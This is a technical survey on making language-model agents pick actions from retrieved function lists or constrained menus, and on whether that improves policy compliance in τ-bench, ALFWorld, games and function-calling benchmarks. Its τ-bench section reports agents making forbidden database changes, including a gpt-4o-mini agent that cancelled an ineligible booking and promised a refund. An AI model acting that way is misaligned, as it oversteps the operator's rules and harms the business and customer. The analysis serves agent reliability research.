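# Choosing actions from retrieved functions instead of generating them: effects on how well language-model agents follow rules

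## Choosing an action from a list: the design and why it might help with rules

A language model is a program that continues text. A language-model agent puts such a model in a loop with other software. The model reads a description of the situation and writes text, and the software either passes the text to a person or carries it out as an action and reports the result. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides an agent's output into free text, which is for someone to read and changes nothing outside the conversation, and structured actions, which fetch new information or alter the environment.

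Many structured actions are function calls. A function, which many papers call a "tool", is a named operation with typed arguments. An airline's booking system might offer `cancel_reservation`, which takes a reservation number. The model writes the function's name and the reservation number in a fixed format, and the program runs the operation on the booking database and returns the result to the model as text.

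A company that lets an agent act on its systems usually gives it a policy, a written set of rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes one for a fictional airline. Any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers may still cancel, but economy and basic economy passengers may cancel only if they bought travel insurance that covers their reason. The agent must also list the details and get an explicit "yes" before it changes anything. The cancellation function enforces none of the eligibility rules. According to the policy, the API, which is the set of functions the agent uses to reach the database, "does not check these for the agent".

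An agent can fail at this job in several ways. It can call a function that does not exist, such as `refund_ticket`. It can make a valid but wrong call, such as changing the flights when the customer wanted to cancel. It can cancel too early, before it has looked up the fare or asked the customer to confirm. It can also look everything up correctly and then cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. Making the agent choose from a short prepared list should eliminate invented functions and may reduce valid but wrong calls. It is much less obvious whether the list would help prevent forbidden cancellations.

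### The loop, step by step

Suppose an airline has 200 functions and a customer writes that her plans have changed and she wants to cancel her trip. An agent that retrieves functions and then selects among them would work like this:

1. The program writes a short description of the situation: the customer's request and, in some systems, the functions the agent has already called.
2. An embedding model turns that description into a vector, a long row of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program has already done the same for the description of each function.
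3. A retriever scores all 200 functions against the situation. A common score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.
4. The retriever keeps the K best, say five. This is top-K retrieval, and the five functions are the shortlist.
5. The model reads the conversation, the policy and the shortlist, and picks one function or none.
6. The model fills in the arguments.
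7. The program executes the call and adds the result to what the model can see.
8. The loop starts again from the changed situation, until the task is over.

Patel, Belli and colleagues (2025) formalize the selection part in *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling*. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all functions, $q$ the request and $f_{0:t-1}$ the functions chosen so far. A retriever $\omega$ returns a subset $\mathcal{F}_t \subseteq \mathcal{F}$, and the model picks the next function $f_t$ after reading a prompt that contains this subset. The step is correct if $f_t$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}_t^*$, the set of functions that would be right at that point.

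The usefulness of the list depends heavily on what information the retriever uses. Many retrievers compare the function descriptions with the request alone, build the list once and keep it for the whole task. In the airline case, such a retriever will rank `cancel_reservation` high from the first message, although the agent first needs `get_reservation_details`, whose description has little to do with cancelling. Other retrievers use only the last function called and propose the functions that usually follow it, regardless of what the customer wanted. Patel and colleagues use both the request and the history, and learn from example tasks which functions tend to come next.

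Designs also differ in how strictly they limit the model to the retrieved functions. Patel and colleagues distinguish a hard mask, which removes every other function from the prompt, from a soft mask, which shows the full catalogue but marks the retrieved functions as preferred. With a soft mask, the model can still choose a function that the retriever missed. They also suggest a fallback for unfamiliar requests: the program gives the model the full catalogue whenever the retriever's confidence is low.

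The option to pick no function deserves more care than it usually gets, because the right move in customer service is often to ask a question or refuse. Model providers offer a setting that forces a function call at every turn. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), a test of tax and benefit calculations, found that this setting switched off extended reasoning in some Claude models, and that three newer ones (Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) reject forced calls.

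### Three ways to restrict the choice

Showing the model a list and asking it to choose one entry seems to be the oldest of the available restrictions. Li, Leung and Shen (2024) call it "constrain-then-select" in *Towards Goal-oriented Prompt Engineering for Large Language Models*. The developer fixes the set of actions beforehand, and the model chooses among them. One system in their survey answers questions about long documents by choosing from operations such as finding a definition or comparing two things.

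Their survey contrasts this with "select-then-mapping", where the model writes an action in its own words and a program replaces it with the most similar allowed action, again by cosine similarity between embeddings. Researchers built these systems for simulated environments that accept only a few actions, because what the models wrote often didn't exactly match any of them.

Constrained decoding restricts what a model can write while it is writing. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one the program blocks every token that would lead to an output outside the allowed set. For example, once the model has written `cancel_`, it can continue only with tokens that lead to a real function name.

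The three methods behave differently when the model, if unrestricted, would choose an action outside the list. With a list in the prompt, the model can still write a name that is not on it, and the program must catch this and return an error. Mapping always produces an allowed action, even when none fits. If an agent writes "waive the cancellation fee", mapping might replace this with `cancel_reservation`, so an invented action that would have done no harm leads to a real cancellation. Blocking tokens guarantees a name from the list, but not a sensible one, and its effect on the quality of the choice has to be tested.

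### Reasons to expect better rule-following

The most obvious reason a list might help is that the agent can no longer invent functions. Li and colleagues note that actions models generate unaided are often invalid. But a list restricts only the function names, so the agent can still make up arguments. In tests with an online shop, Yao and colleagues counted calls that referred to nonexistent users, products, orders or items. OpenAI's gpt-4o made 0.46 such calls per task and the weaker gpt-3.5-turbo made 2.08, although both were using real functions.

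A shortlist also removes distractors. Yao and colleagues' shop has one function for changing the items in a pending order and another for exchanging items in a delivered one, and a customer who asks to swap a lamp might need either. A catalogue of hundreds of functions contains more of these similar pairs.

A shortlist also shortens the prompt because it includes fewer function definitions. When gpt-4o worked in the shop, input text made up 95.9% of the agent's cost, which Yao and colleagues attributed mainly to the policy and the function definitions. A model would plausibly overlook fewer rules when less material surrounds them, but a lower cost is not evidence of that.

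The most direct reason this design might help with rules is that a designer can attach them to functions. The shop's exchange function has two rules in its description: the agent can return or exchange a delivered order only once, and it must explain the exchange and ask for a yes or no. With five functions on the list, the model can read each one's rules when it chooses, instead of recalling them from a handbook it read many turns earlier. A designer can also put a rule into the function's code. Yao and colleagues did this with delivery status, so the function returns an error if the agent tries to exchange an undelivered order. Another option is to keep a function off the list until its preconditions hold.

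Of these reasons, only attaching rules directly addresses whether the agent follows the policy. The others make it easier to find the right function, but the agent can still use that function on the wrong reservation.

### Measuring rule-following: τ-bench and pass^k

τ-bench is a common test of whether agents follow a policy while they talk to a customer. Yao and colleagues built it at Sierra, a company that deploys customer-service agents. Each task has a hidden script for a customer, whom a second language model plays. The agent sees the policy and the functions, talks with the customer, and calls functions that read or change a database. The first version had 115 tasks in retail and 50 in the airline domain.

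Each script is written so that the policy and the customer's wishes together permit exactly one outcome. At the end of the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches that outcome and whether the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the amount saved. It doesn't score the style of the conversation. The reward is the product of the two checks, so failing either gives zero.

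This makes grading easy and consistent, but it misses some violations. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without asking for confirmation. When the policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct database is often the unchanged one, so an agent that refuses every request gets full marks on those tasks.

To measure reliability, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task correctly in all of k independent attempts. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate is

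$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right],$$

where the average runs over tasks. Take one task with six successes in eight attempts. Its pass^1 is 0.75. For k = 4 there are 15 ways to draw four successes out of 70 ways to draw four attempts, so pass^4 is 0.21. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works, would be 1 for the same record. That suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the one that runs. An airline gets one attempt per customer.

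In 2024 the best agent, built on gpt-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. The airline score was low partly because of faults in the benchmark. According to Princeton HAL's leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, including answer keys that contradict the policy. The best accuracy listed there is 58.8%, compared with 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the other 26 tasks.

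Models have improved a great deal since. Sierra published a second version, τ²-bench, in June 2025 and a third, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. The third version corrected many of the old tasks and reported scores of about 85% for text agents with reasoning. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to model providers, runs a *τ²-Bench* leaderboard on which GPT-5.1 led the airline domain with 80.0% on 20 November 2026. Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare because changing the model that plays the customer changes them all. Still, the best airline scores on these leaderboards leave roughly one task in five unsolved.

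Agents are still less consistent than their average scores suggest. *GRADUS* (2026) reports *τ²-bench* runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 averages 0.90 over three domains but scores 0.82 on pass^3, which requires success in all three attempts. GPT-5.2 averages 0.86 and scores 0.76 on pass^3. Newer models also score lower on other kinds of work when every attempt must succeed. On the auditing tasks of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.69 on one attempt and 0.44 on eight out of eight. On business workflows, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 58.3% for a single attempt and 46.9% for all twenty.

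τ-bench also gives a first hint of how much a shortlist could do, because its catalogues are already short: 15 functions in retail and 13 in the airline domain. Long lists cannot explain the failures. Yao and colleagues went through 36 failed retail conversations by hand. In 55% of them the agent had supplied a wrong argument or wrong information, in 25% it had misread the domain or its rules and made the wrong kind of call, and in 19% it had completed only part of a compound request. They also removed the policy from the prompt altogether. In retail, gpt-4o lost only 4.4 points, which suggests that it had been getting by on common sense. In the airline domain, with its more arbitrary rules, it lost 22.4.

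### When a shortlist pays

A little arithmetic separates what a shortlist can change from what it cannot. Call the chance that the shortlist contains the needed function its coverage, $C$. Call the chance that the model then picks that function its selection accuracy, $S_K$. Let $R$ be the chance that the call and its arguments obey the rules. Then

$$P(\text{correct step}) = C \times S_K \times R.$$

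This simplification assumes that the factors are independent, so each has one fixed value regardless of the other factors and of earlier steps. In real agents, a request that is hard for the retriever may also be hard for the model, and an agent that detects a missing function may recover by searching again.

With the full list, coverage is 1 and the chance of a correct step is $S_{\text{full}} \times R$. The shortlist does better when $C \times S_K \times R > S_{\text{full}} \times R$. As long as $R$ is the same on both sides it cancels, which leaves the break-even condition

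$$C \times S_K > S_{\text{full}}.$$

Since $S_K$ cannot exceed 1, retrieval can improve accuracy only if coverage is higher than the model's accuracy on the full list. A model that already picks correctly 98% of the time gains nothing from a retriever that finds the needed function 97% of the time. The more accurate a model is on the full list, the higher a retriever's coverage must be for it to be worth using.

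Patel and colleagues' results include a real example of this. They tested three small Qwen 3 models on TaskBench DailyLife, a set of everyday tasks. The figures are the percentage of steps with the right function. For the shortlists, this percentage corresponds roughly to $C \times S_K$.

| What the retriever uses | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retriever: full list | 12.8 | 66.7 | 83.5 |
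| Last function called | 11.5 | 60.0 | 64.7 |
| Request only | 19.6 | 56.6 | 60.4 |
| Request and history, by clustering | 23.7 | 60.2 | 64.7 |
| Request and history, by a trained classifier | 45.9 | 83.1 | 89.0 |

The clustering retriever nearly doubles the smallest model's accuracy but lowers the largest model's by almost 19 points. Only the trained classifier improves on the full list for every model. Part of its advantage comes from learning from a large set of solved examples, which gives it knowledge the full-list condition lacks. The program also shows the model the classifier's probabilities, so the gain does not come only from shortening the list.

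With the largest model, all four shortlists raised the share of tasks completed without any error, from 13.5% to between 19.3% and 31.8%, even though three of them lowered accuracy per step. The formula cannot explain this result by multiplying average step accuracies. Mistakes under a shortlist may be concentrated in the same tasks, or the shorter list may also help the model with function arguments. Either would violate the independence assumption.

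The numbers in this airline cancellation example are invented. The airline has 200 functions, and an eligible customer wants to cancel. The task takes five steps: find her profile, open the reservation, check the insurance, cancel, and send a refund notice. For simplicity, the three probabilities are the same at every step.

| Invented numbers | Full list | Shortlist, good retriever | Shortlist, weaker retriever |
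|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Selection accuracy | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right function (product) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Call obeys the rules | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One correct step | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Five correct steps | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Break-even coverage here is 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.89, and the weaker retriever falls just short of it. With that retriever, the agent does slightly worse than it would with the full catalogue, even though the model picks much more accurately from the retrieved list. Small gaps in coverage add up over five steps, so even the good retriever will leave out a needed function at least once in 14% of tasks.

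The rule factor limits the overall result. Even with perfect retrieval and selection, five steps at 0.90 each give only 0.59. Keeping the full list but raising the rule factor to 0.99 gives 0.42, slightly better than the good shortlist. In practice the risk varies by step, since lookups seldom break a rule and most of the risk comes from the cancellation.

Agents do lose points on this factor. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded every database change in τ²-bench's airline and retail domains and found a forbidden one in 11.1% of the episodes that ran without extra safety checks. OpenRouter describes one case in detail. A customer asked gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, to cancel a basic economy booking that was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance. The agent opened the reservation, which showed all three facts, but cancelled it anyway and promised a $208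 refund. In another run, the same model refused the same request.

Top-K retrieval would not have prevented that cancellation. The customer asked to cancel, so any list that ranks functions by relevance should put `cancel_reservation` at the top, even when the policy forbids the call. The third factor changes only if the rules help determine which functions are listed. A program could read the booking time, cabin and insurance status from the database and withhold the function when they rule out a cancellation, so the model could not make the forbidden call. It could not check the customer's reason or her "yes" this way, because both exist only in the conversation. A filter can also remove a function for an action the customer is entitled to, which lowers coverage. Im's safety checks also rejected valid requests, apparently because the summary of evidence they used omitted the order status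 and the customer's authentication.

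## Household tasks and games: agents with and without a list of legal actions

A retriever can leave out the function an agent needs. Simulated worlds and board games can avoid this problem because the program that runs the game can list every action that is legal at that moment. Coverage is then 1, so comparing agents with and without the list isolates the list's effect. Researchers who study text games call a command admissible if the game can parse it and it changes the game's state.

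### Generating, mapping and scoring candidates

Without a list of legal actions, an agent playing the text adventure Zork 1 faces about 200 billion possible four-word commands, because the game recognises 697 words. Nearly all of these commands are nonsense. Jericho, a research collection of such games, can find the admissible ones by trying every combination of the game's verbs and objects, checking whether anything changed, and returning to the saved position after each try.

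In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) built an agent that did not need a list of admissible commands. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on 426 transcripts of people playing text games other than those used for testing. At each step the resulting system, CALM, proposed the 30 commands a person seemed most likely to type, and a second network, which learned from the game's score, chose one. Over 28 games the agent earned an average of 9.4% of the maximum score, while the best other agent that worked without the list earned 5.6%. An agent with the same kind of choosing network and Jericho's true list earned 13.0%.

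CALM still beat both list-assisted agents in eight of the games. Yao, Rao and colleagues suspect that a full list of legal commands contains many that no player would try, such as "throw egg at sword", and that leaving these out speeds up learning. Cutting CALM's list from 30 commands to 10 lowered the score to 5.6%, probably because the useful commands were often the less common ones. How the agent chose from the list mattered even more than the list's length, since picking at random from the same 30 commands lowered the score to 1.8%.

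By 2022, language models could write plausible plans for household chores without special training. Huang and colleagues (2022) applied the "select-then-mapping" method described earlier to such plans, replacing each step with the most similar admissible action. VirtualHome, a household simulator, could carry out far more of the resulting plans than of the originals, but human judges found a trade-off between how executable the plans were and how correct they were. Agent-S, a later system that follows written procedures, also uses select-then-mapping.

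Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used a real robot in an office kitchen. Their system, SayCan, has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model doesn't write an action at all. The program computes how probable the model finds each description as the next step, and a second model estimates from the robot's current situation whether the skill would work. The robot performs the skill with the highest product:

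$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of skills, $i$ the instruction, $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ the current state, and $c_\pi$ the event that the robot completes the skill. The program adds the chosen description to the prompt and repeats the calculation until it chooses "done".

The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* gives an example where the language model scores "pick up the sponge" highest, although the robot can't yet do so. To use invented numbers, the model might score picking up the sponge at 0.5 and finding one at 0.3, while the robot's chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

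On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. Ahn and colleagues also tested two simpler versions. When the language model chose from the same skills without estimates of whether each would succeed, 67% of plans were correct. When it wrote freely and a program mapped each step to the nearest skill, 74% of plans were correct. So without those estimates, choosing from the list did no better than free writing followed by mapping.

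The estimates helped most on 11 instructions where the right plan depended on the current state, for example on whether the robot had already done part of the job. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% for the plain list and 36% for mapping. The plain list included everything the robot could do in general, without showing which actions were possible at that moment. Replacing PaLM, the language model used in the main tests, with the smaller FLAN reduced correct plans from 84% to 70%, although the skills and estimates were the same. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the estimates.

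More recent agents often skip the separate scoring and read the legal actions in the prompt. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training agents, uses a typical prompt of this kind. The prompt contains the current observation, the legal actions, and an instruction to reason and then write one action between two tags. If the model writes an action that isn't on the list, the program sends it a different message instead of the next observation.

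### ALFWorld with and without the list

PEARL's prompt is for ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks. *Multi²* (2026) gives the example of cleaning a spatula and putting it on the dining table. The agent moves between places, opens containers and handles objects, and the environment can supply the full list of admissible commands at every step. Researchers can therefore run the same agent on the same tasks with and without that list.

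Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* while studying a different question: whether a model acts better after learning to predict what its actions will cause. They trained several versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One version earned rewards for predicting the next observation correctly, another earned them for matching an observation from an unrelated step, and a third had its rewards decided by coin flip. Two more versions learned from a teacher model that saw either the correct observation or an unrelated one.

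Each version attempted every task 64 times, with at most 30 steps per attempt. Depending on the condition, the prompt contained either every admissible command or only eleven patterns, such as "take (object) from (receptacle)", in which the model had to fill in the names. In the table, success is the percentage of attempts that completed the task. A failed action is a step at which the environment did nothing because the model's answer was unreadable, had the wrong form or was impossible at that moment.

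| Version of the model | Success, list (%) | Success, no list (%) | Failed actions, list (%) | Failed actions, no list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.5 | 0.02 | 63.3 | 98.4 |
| Rewards for correct predictions | 37.3 | 9.0 | 19.4 | 65.3 |
| Rewards for mismatched predictions | 34.6 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 49.6 |
| Rewards by coin flip | 30.4 | 14.3 | 19.5 | 55.7 |
| Teacher with correct observation | 29.3 | 4.8 | 37.6 | 71.5 |
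| Teacher with mismatched observation | 26.7 | 4.9 | 35.8 | 63.5 |

The list of legal actions more than doubled the success rate of every version. The untrained model solved 56.2% of the tasks at least once in 64 attempts with the list, but only 1.1% without it.

The failures with the list are more surprising, because the environment should have accepted any command copied from it, yet the untrained model produced nothing executable on almost two-thirds of its steps. Presumably it wrote commands that weren't on the list or ignored the required format. Training made these failures much less common, even when the rewards were random, so the improvement can't have depended on learning how the household works.

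Fewer failed actions also didn't always mean more completed tasks. The version trained on mismatched predictions had the fewest failed actions with the list, but it completed fewer tasks than the version trained on correct predictions. The latter was the best version, yet it still failed in 63% of its attempts. It succeeded in 71% of attempts when it had to place one object and in under 6% when it had to place two.

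Of the three reward-trained versions, the one rewarded for correct predictions performed best with the list and worst without it. A developer who compared these agents only with the list would therefore pick the one that performs worst when it has to write its own commands.

Che and colleagues also looked at the reasoning the model wrote before each action. The untrained model mentioned an object it had already seen in 45.6% of steps with the list and 7.5% without it. It weighed two or more alternative actions in 7.7% of steps with the list and 1.0% without it, and dropped a proposed action for another in 6.0% and 0.7%, respectively. The coin-flip version weighed alternatives in 12.7% of steps with the list and 8.3% without it.

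These differences suggest that seeing candidates prompts a little comparison. Even with the list, no version compared alternatives in more than about one step in eight. The measurements are also rough. Another language model labelled 300 steps per condition, and a later review confirmed only 40 of 60 steps that it had labelled as changes of mind. Some of the extra references to objects may be copied from the list, which is full of object names.

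The list may also help by revealing where things are, since a command like "take apple 1 from fridge 1" can be admissible only if the apple is in the fridge. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed search order and one observed fact about each container are enough to solve ALFWorld, and that the admissible list supplies this fact on its own. Part of the benefit in the table could therefore come from this extra information rather than from the narrower choice.

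The same paper tested six open models with changes such as a decoy list. Agents already trained on ALFWorld relied on both the observations and the list, and mostly ignored reports that an action had failed. Their training included no misleading lists, which might explain some of this behavior. It would still be harmful in a system where a fallible retriever supplies the list.

### A numbered menu that the model cannot leave

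*Reflect-RL* (Zhou, Du and Li, 2024) numbers all valid actions in the prompt, and the model answers with a single token, the number of its choice. Constrained decoding blocks all other tokens, so the model can't choose an action outside the list.

This also takes less computation than scoring every action, as SayCan does. Zhou and colleagues give rough sizes for their tasks: 500 tokens to describe the situation and 500 possible actions of about five tokens each. They assume that the computation needed to read a text grows with the square of its length. Scoring the actions one at a time then takes 500 passes over 505 tokens, or about 128 million units of work. Reading the situation and all the actions together once takes $3{,}000^2$, or 9 million units, about a fourteenth as much. Storing the computation for the shared part of the prompt would narrow the gap.

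Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL (1.56 billion parameters) on ALFWorld tasks that involve picking up a tomato. It never succeeded when they trained it only on worked examples, or only by trial and error with rewards. With both kinds of training, it succeeded in 66% of runs, and in 74% when a second model first wrote a short analysis of the situation. GPT-4, a much larger model, succeeded in 84% without this training. These figures come from only four tasks with 25 runs each. The list of legal actions apparently stayed the same across the GPT-2 XL versions, so the large differences must come from how well each version chose from it.

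### From legal moves to good moves

How much a list helps depends partly on whether the model can work out the legal actions by itself. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tests this with Ludo, a board game whose simple rules are explained in the prompt. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku made illegal moves less than 1% of the time, so a list could have prevented very few. Qwen-2.5-7B made them about 40% of the time, though never when it only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already in play. The large effect in ALFWorld comes from a model of the same family and size as Qwen-2.5-7B, and stronger models may gain much less.

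Chess is harder because whether a move is legal depends on the whole board. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1 produced legal moves 68% to 75% of the time without a list of legal moves and 97% to 98% of the time with one, depending on how the prompt presented the game so far. Even at 98% per move, the chance of playing 40 moves without an invalid answer is only about 45% if mistakes are independent, so a program still has to check every answer.

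*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the check part of training. Its method, verbalized action masking, puts two lists in the prompt, one of all legal moves and one of allowed moves, which may be shorter. The model has to choose an allowed move. If it names any other move, or writes something the program can't read, it gets a fixed penalty and the attempt ends. The method doesn't block tokens, so the model can still name a move outside the allowed list, but it learns that doing so is always penalized.

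The lists of allowed moves also change from round to round, so that the model tries moves it would otherwise neglect. In each round the model gives eight answers. If none is the move that a strong chess program rates highest, the training program removes the moves already tried from the list and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds.

Zhang and colleagues' method beat ordinary reinforcement learning both on 10,000 chess puzzles and in complete games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. On the puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with their method outperformed a 7-billion-parameter model trained the ordinary way. Both kinds of training put every legal move in the prompt, so the gain came from exploring different moves during training and is not evidence that adding a list improves play.

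Having a complete list of legal moves did little to help the models choose well. To collect examples for another comparison, Zhang and colleagues showed the models 100,000 positions with all legal moves listed, sampled eight answers for each, and kept only those that matched the known solution. The smaller model was correct in 5.7% of its answers and the larger one in 8.9%. Some of the rejected answers were illegal or malformed, but a chess position often has 30 or more legal moves, and nearly all of them fail to solve the puzzle.

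Knowing what each legal action would lead to helps much more. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) describes an ALFWorld system that copies the game before each decision, tries every admissible command in its own copy, and chooses after seeing the results. It solved 116 of 134 new games within 50 steps. This score isn't fairly comparable with those of ordinary agents, because the system can see what is inside a container before opening it in the actual game. Many real actions, such as sending a payment, can't be tried in a copy first.

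Which actions count as legal also depends on who draws up the list. Zhou and colleagues built a taxi game in which driving into a wall or dropping the passenger in the wrong place ends the attempt. GPT-4 chose a valid action at about 70% of steps and never delivered a passenger. At that rate, it would choose ten valid actions in a row only about 3% of the time. A menu of the taxi's controls wouldn't prevent invalid actions, since "drive north" is a real command even when there is a wall to the north. The game would have to remove that command from the menu whenever a wall blocks the way.

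A game engine can do this because it already contains the rules. The airline's booking system doesn't contain the cancellation policy, so a list of every call it accepts would include forbidden cancellations as legal moves.

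## Restricting the function name while the model writes

When a program numbers the legal actions, as in the Reflect-RL games, it only has to constrain one token. Function names usually take several tokens, and the tokens the program can allow next depend on what the model has written so far.

### Masking tokens and scoring names

For constrained decoding, developers often store the allowed names in a prefix tree, also called a trie. Each branch adds one token, and each path from the root to the end of a branch spells one name. At each step the program finds its place in the tree, sets the probability of every blocked token to zero, and scales up the others until they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this step, in slightly fuller notation, as

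$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the next token, $s_{<t}$ the text before it, $V_C$ the set of allowed tokens, and $Z_t$ the total probability the model assigned to allowed tokens.

Suppose an airline has only three functions, `cancel_reservation`, `cancel_insurance` and `change_reservation`, whose names are each two tokens long, and a customer wants to cancel her trip. Suppose also that the model always takes the most probable token available, and that for the first token it gives `refund` a probability of 0.40, `cancel` 0.35 and `change` 0.25. Without the mask, it starts with `refund`, which begins none of the three function names. The mask blocks `refund`, so the model writes `cancel`. For the second token, it gives `_booking` 0.50, `_reservation` 0.30 and `_insurance` 0.20. The mask blocks `_booking`, so the model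 writes `_reservation` and calls the correct function, `cancel_reservation`.

The alternative is to score whole names, much as SayCan scored descriptions of skills. The program takes the probability the model gives each token of a candidate name, adds up the logarithms, and chooses the name with the highest sum. This gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the model gives `_reservation` a probability of 0.90 after `change`. The last column shows how often the model would write each name under the mask if it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

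| Name | Probability without a mask | Summed log-probability | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cancel_reservation` | 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 | −2.25 | 0.35 |
| `cancel_insurance` | 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.070 | −2.66 | 0.23 |
| `change_reservation` | 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 | −1.49 | 0.42 |

Scoring picks `change_reservation`, a valid call but the wrong one. The model gave cancelling more probability than changing, but half of the probability for cancelling went to `cancel_booking`, which doesn't exist. With other probabilities, masking would make the mistake instead, because it chooses the first token without taking the second into account. Both methods rely on probabilities the model already had, so neither improves the model's understanding of the request.

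### Forced names in "Brief Is Better"

*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) measured how much forcing the function name helps and compared this with letting the model reason first. It used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. Each task gives a request and two to four functions, and the model has to name the right function and fill in its arguments. Qi tested the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

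Each model first reasoned for a fixed number of tokens, from 0 to 512, and then wrote the call. In the constrained version, the model also reasoned freely, but the program then scored every candidate function name by its summed log-probability and inserted the highest-scoring one. The model then wrote the arguments without constraint. The table gives the percentage of fully correct calls.

| Reasoning tokens | 1.5 billion, free name | 1.5 billion, forced name | 7 billion, free name | 7 billion, forced name |
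|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 47.5 | 40.5 | 58.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 63.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 58.0 | 18.0 | 33.5 |

Restricting the function name to those on the list prevents the model from inventing functions. But without reasoning, the smaller model had invented a function in only 3% of tasks, so there was little to gain. It had chosen the wrong function from the list in 30.5% of tasks, and the restriction lowered this only to 24.5%. For the larger model, the same error fell from 16.0% to 9.5%.

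Brief reasoning fixed this error much better. With 32 tokens of reasoning and no constraint, wrong but valid calls fell to 1.5% for the smaller model and below 1% for the larger one. In one example, the model wrote that Heron's formula gives the area of a triangle from its three sides, then called the function for that formula. Sixteen tokens worked even better, with 71.5% of calls correct for the smaller model and 84.5% for the larger one.

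The larger model scored 19 points lower when the program forced the function name after 32 tokens of reasoning, even though combining the two should have worked at least as well. The forced name was always right, so all the failures were in the arguments. In some, the model wrote malformed text or started what looked like a new message from the user. The smaller model lost only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

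Qi's explanation is that the program inserts the name as fixed text, so the model has to write the arguments from a context it didn't produce, and that the larger model is more sensitive to this. This seems incomplete, because a language model's next-token probabilities depend on the preceding tokens, regardless of what produced them. Inserting exactly the tokens the model would have written should therefore change nothing. But the inserted text may have been split into different tokens, or have used a layout the model wouldn't have chosen.

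Without reasoning, the constraint raised the larger model's accuracy by 18 points, which is also evidence against the idea that forcing the function name generally hurts performance. Choosing fewer wrong functions explains only 6.5 of those points, so most of the gain must have come from better arguments or more readable output. The 19-point loss is a good reason to test the arguments after adding such a constraint, but the loss may be specific to this way of inserting the name.

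Qi also tried a prompt that makes the model choose a function early. The model must begin its reasoning with "Function:" and a name, then list the main arguments before writing the call. With this template, the two models got 64.0% and 83.0% right, and no final call used an invented function. The template doesn't guarantee this, however, because the first name was not on the list in 0.5% and 1.5% of tasks.

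Long reasoning was worse than none for both Qwen models. After 256 tokens of reasoning, the smaller one chose a wrong function from the list in 28% of tasks and invented a function in 18%. For a weather request, it called `photosynthesis.process`. Qi found that these models always used their full token allowance, and suggests that the extra text included second-guessing and premature answers that interfered with the final step. Phi-3-mini, a model from another family, stopped reasoning early in 68% of tasks with the same allowance. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% at 32 tokens to 66.5% at 256, still far above the 29.5% without reasoning.

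The constrained results complicate this account. When the program scored the candidates after the same 256 tokens, it never picked a wrong function for either model. The right name was therefore still the most probable on the list, so the long reasoning can't simply have made the models favour another function. Whatever the cause, the constraint helped most here, raising the smaller model's score from 25% to 58%.

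All three models Qi tested are small, and none was trained to reason at length. The best allowance for a current frontier model could be much longer than 32 tokens.

### Constraining the whole call

An earlier system, FANTASE, constrains the arguments as well as the function name. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *FANTAstic SEquences and Where to Find Them*, extract the permitted functions, argument names and values from the documentation. The program then uses the punctuation of the call to select which list applies, a method they call state tracking. After an opening bracket it allows only that function's argument names, and after an equals sign only the values listed in the documentation, if there are any.

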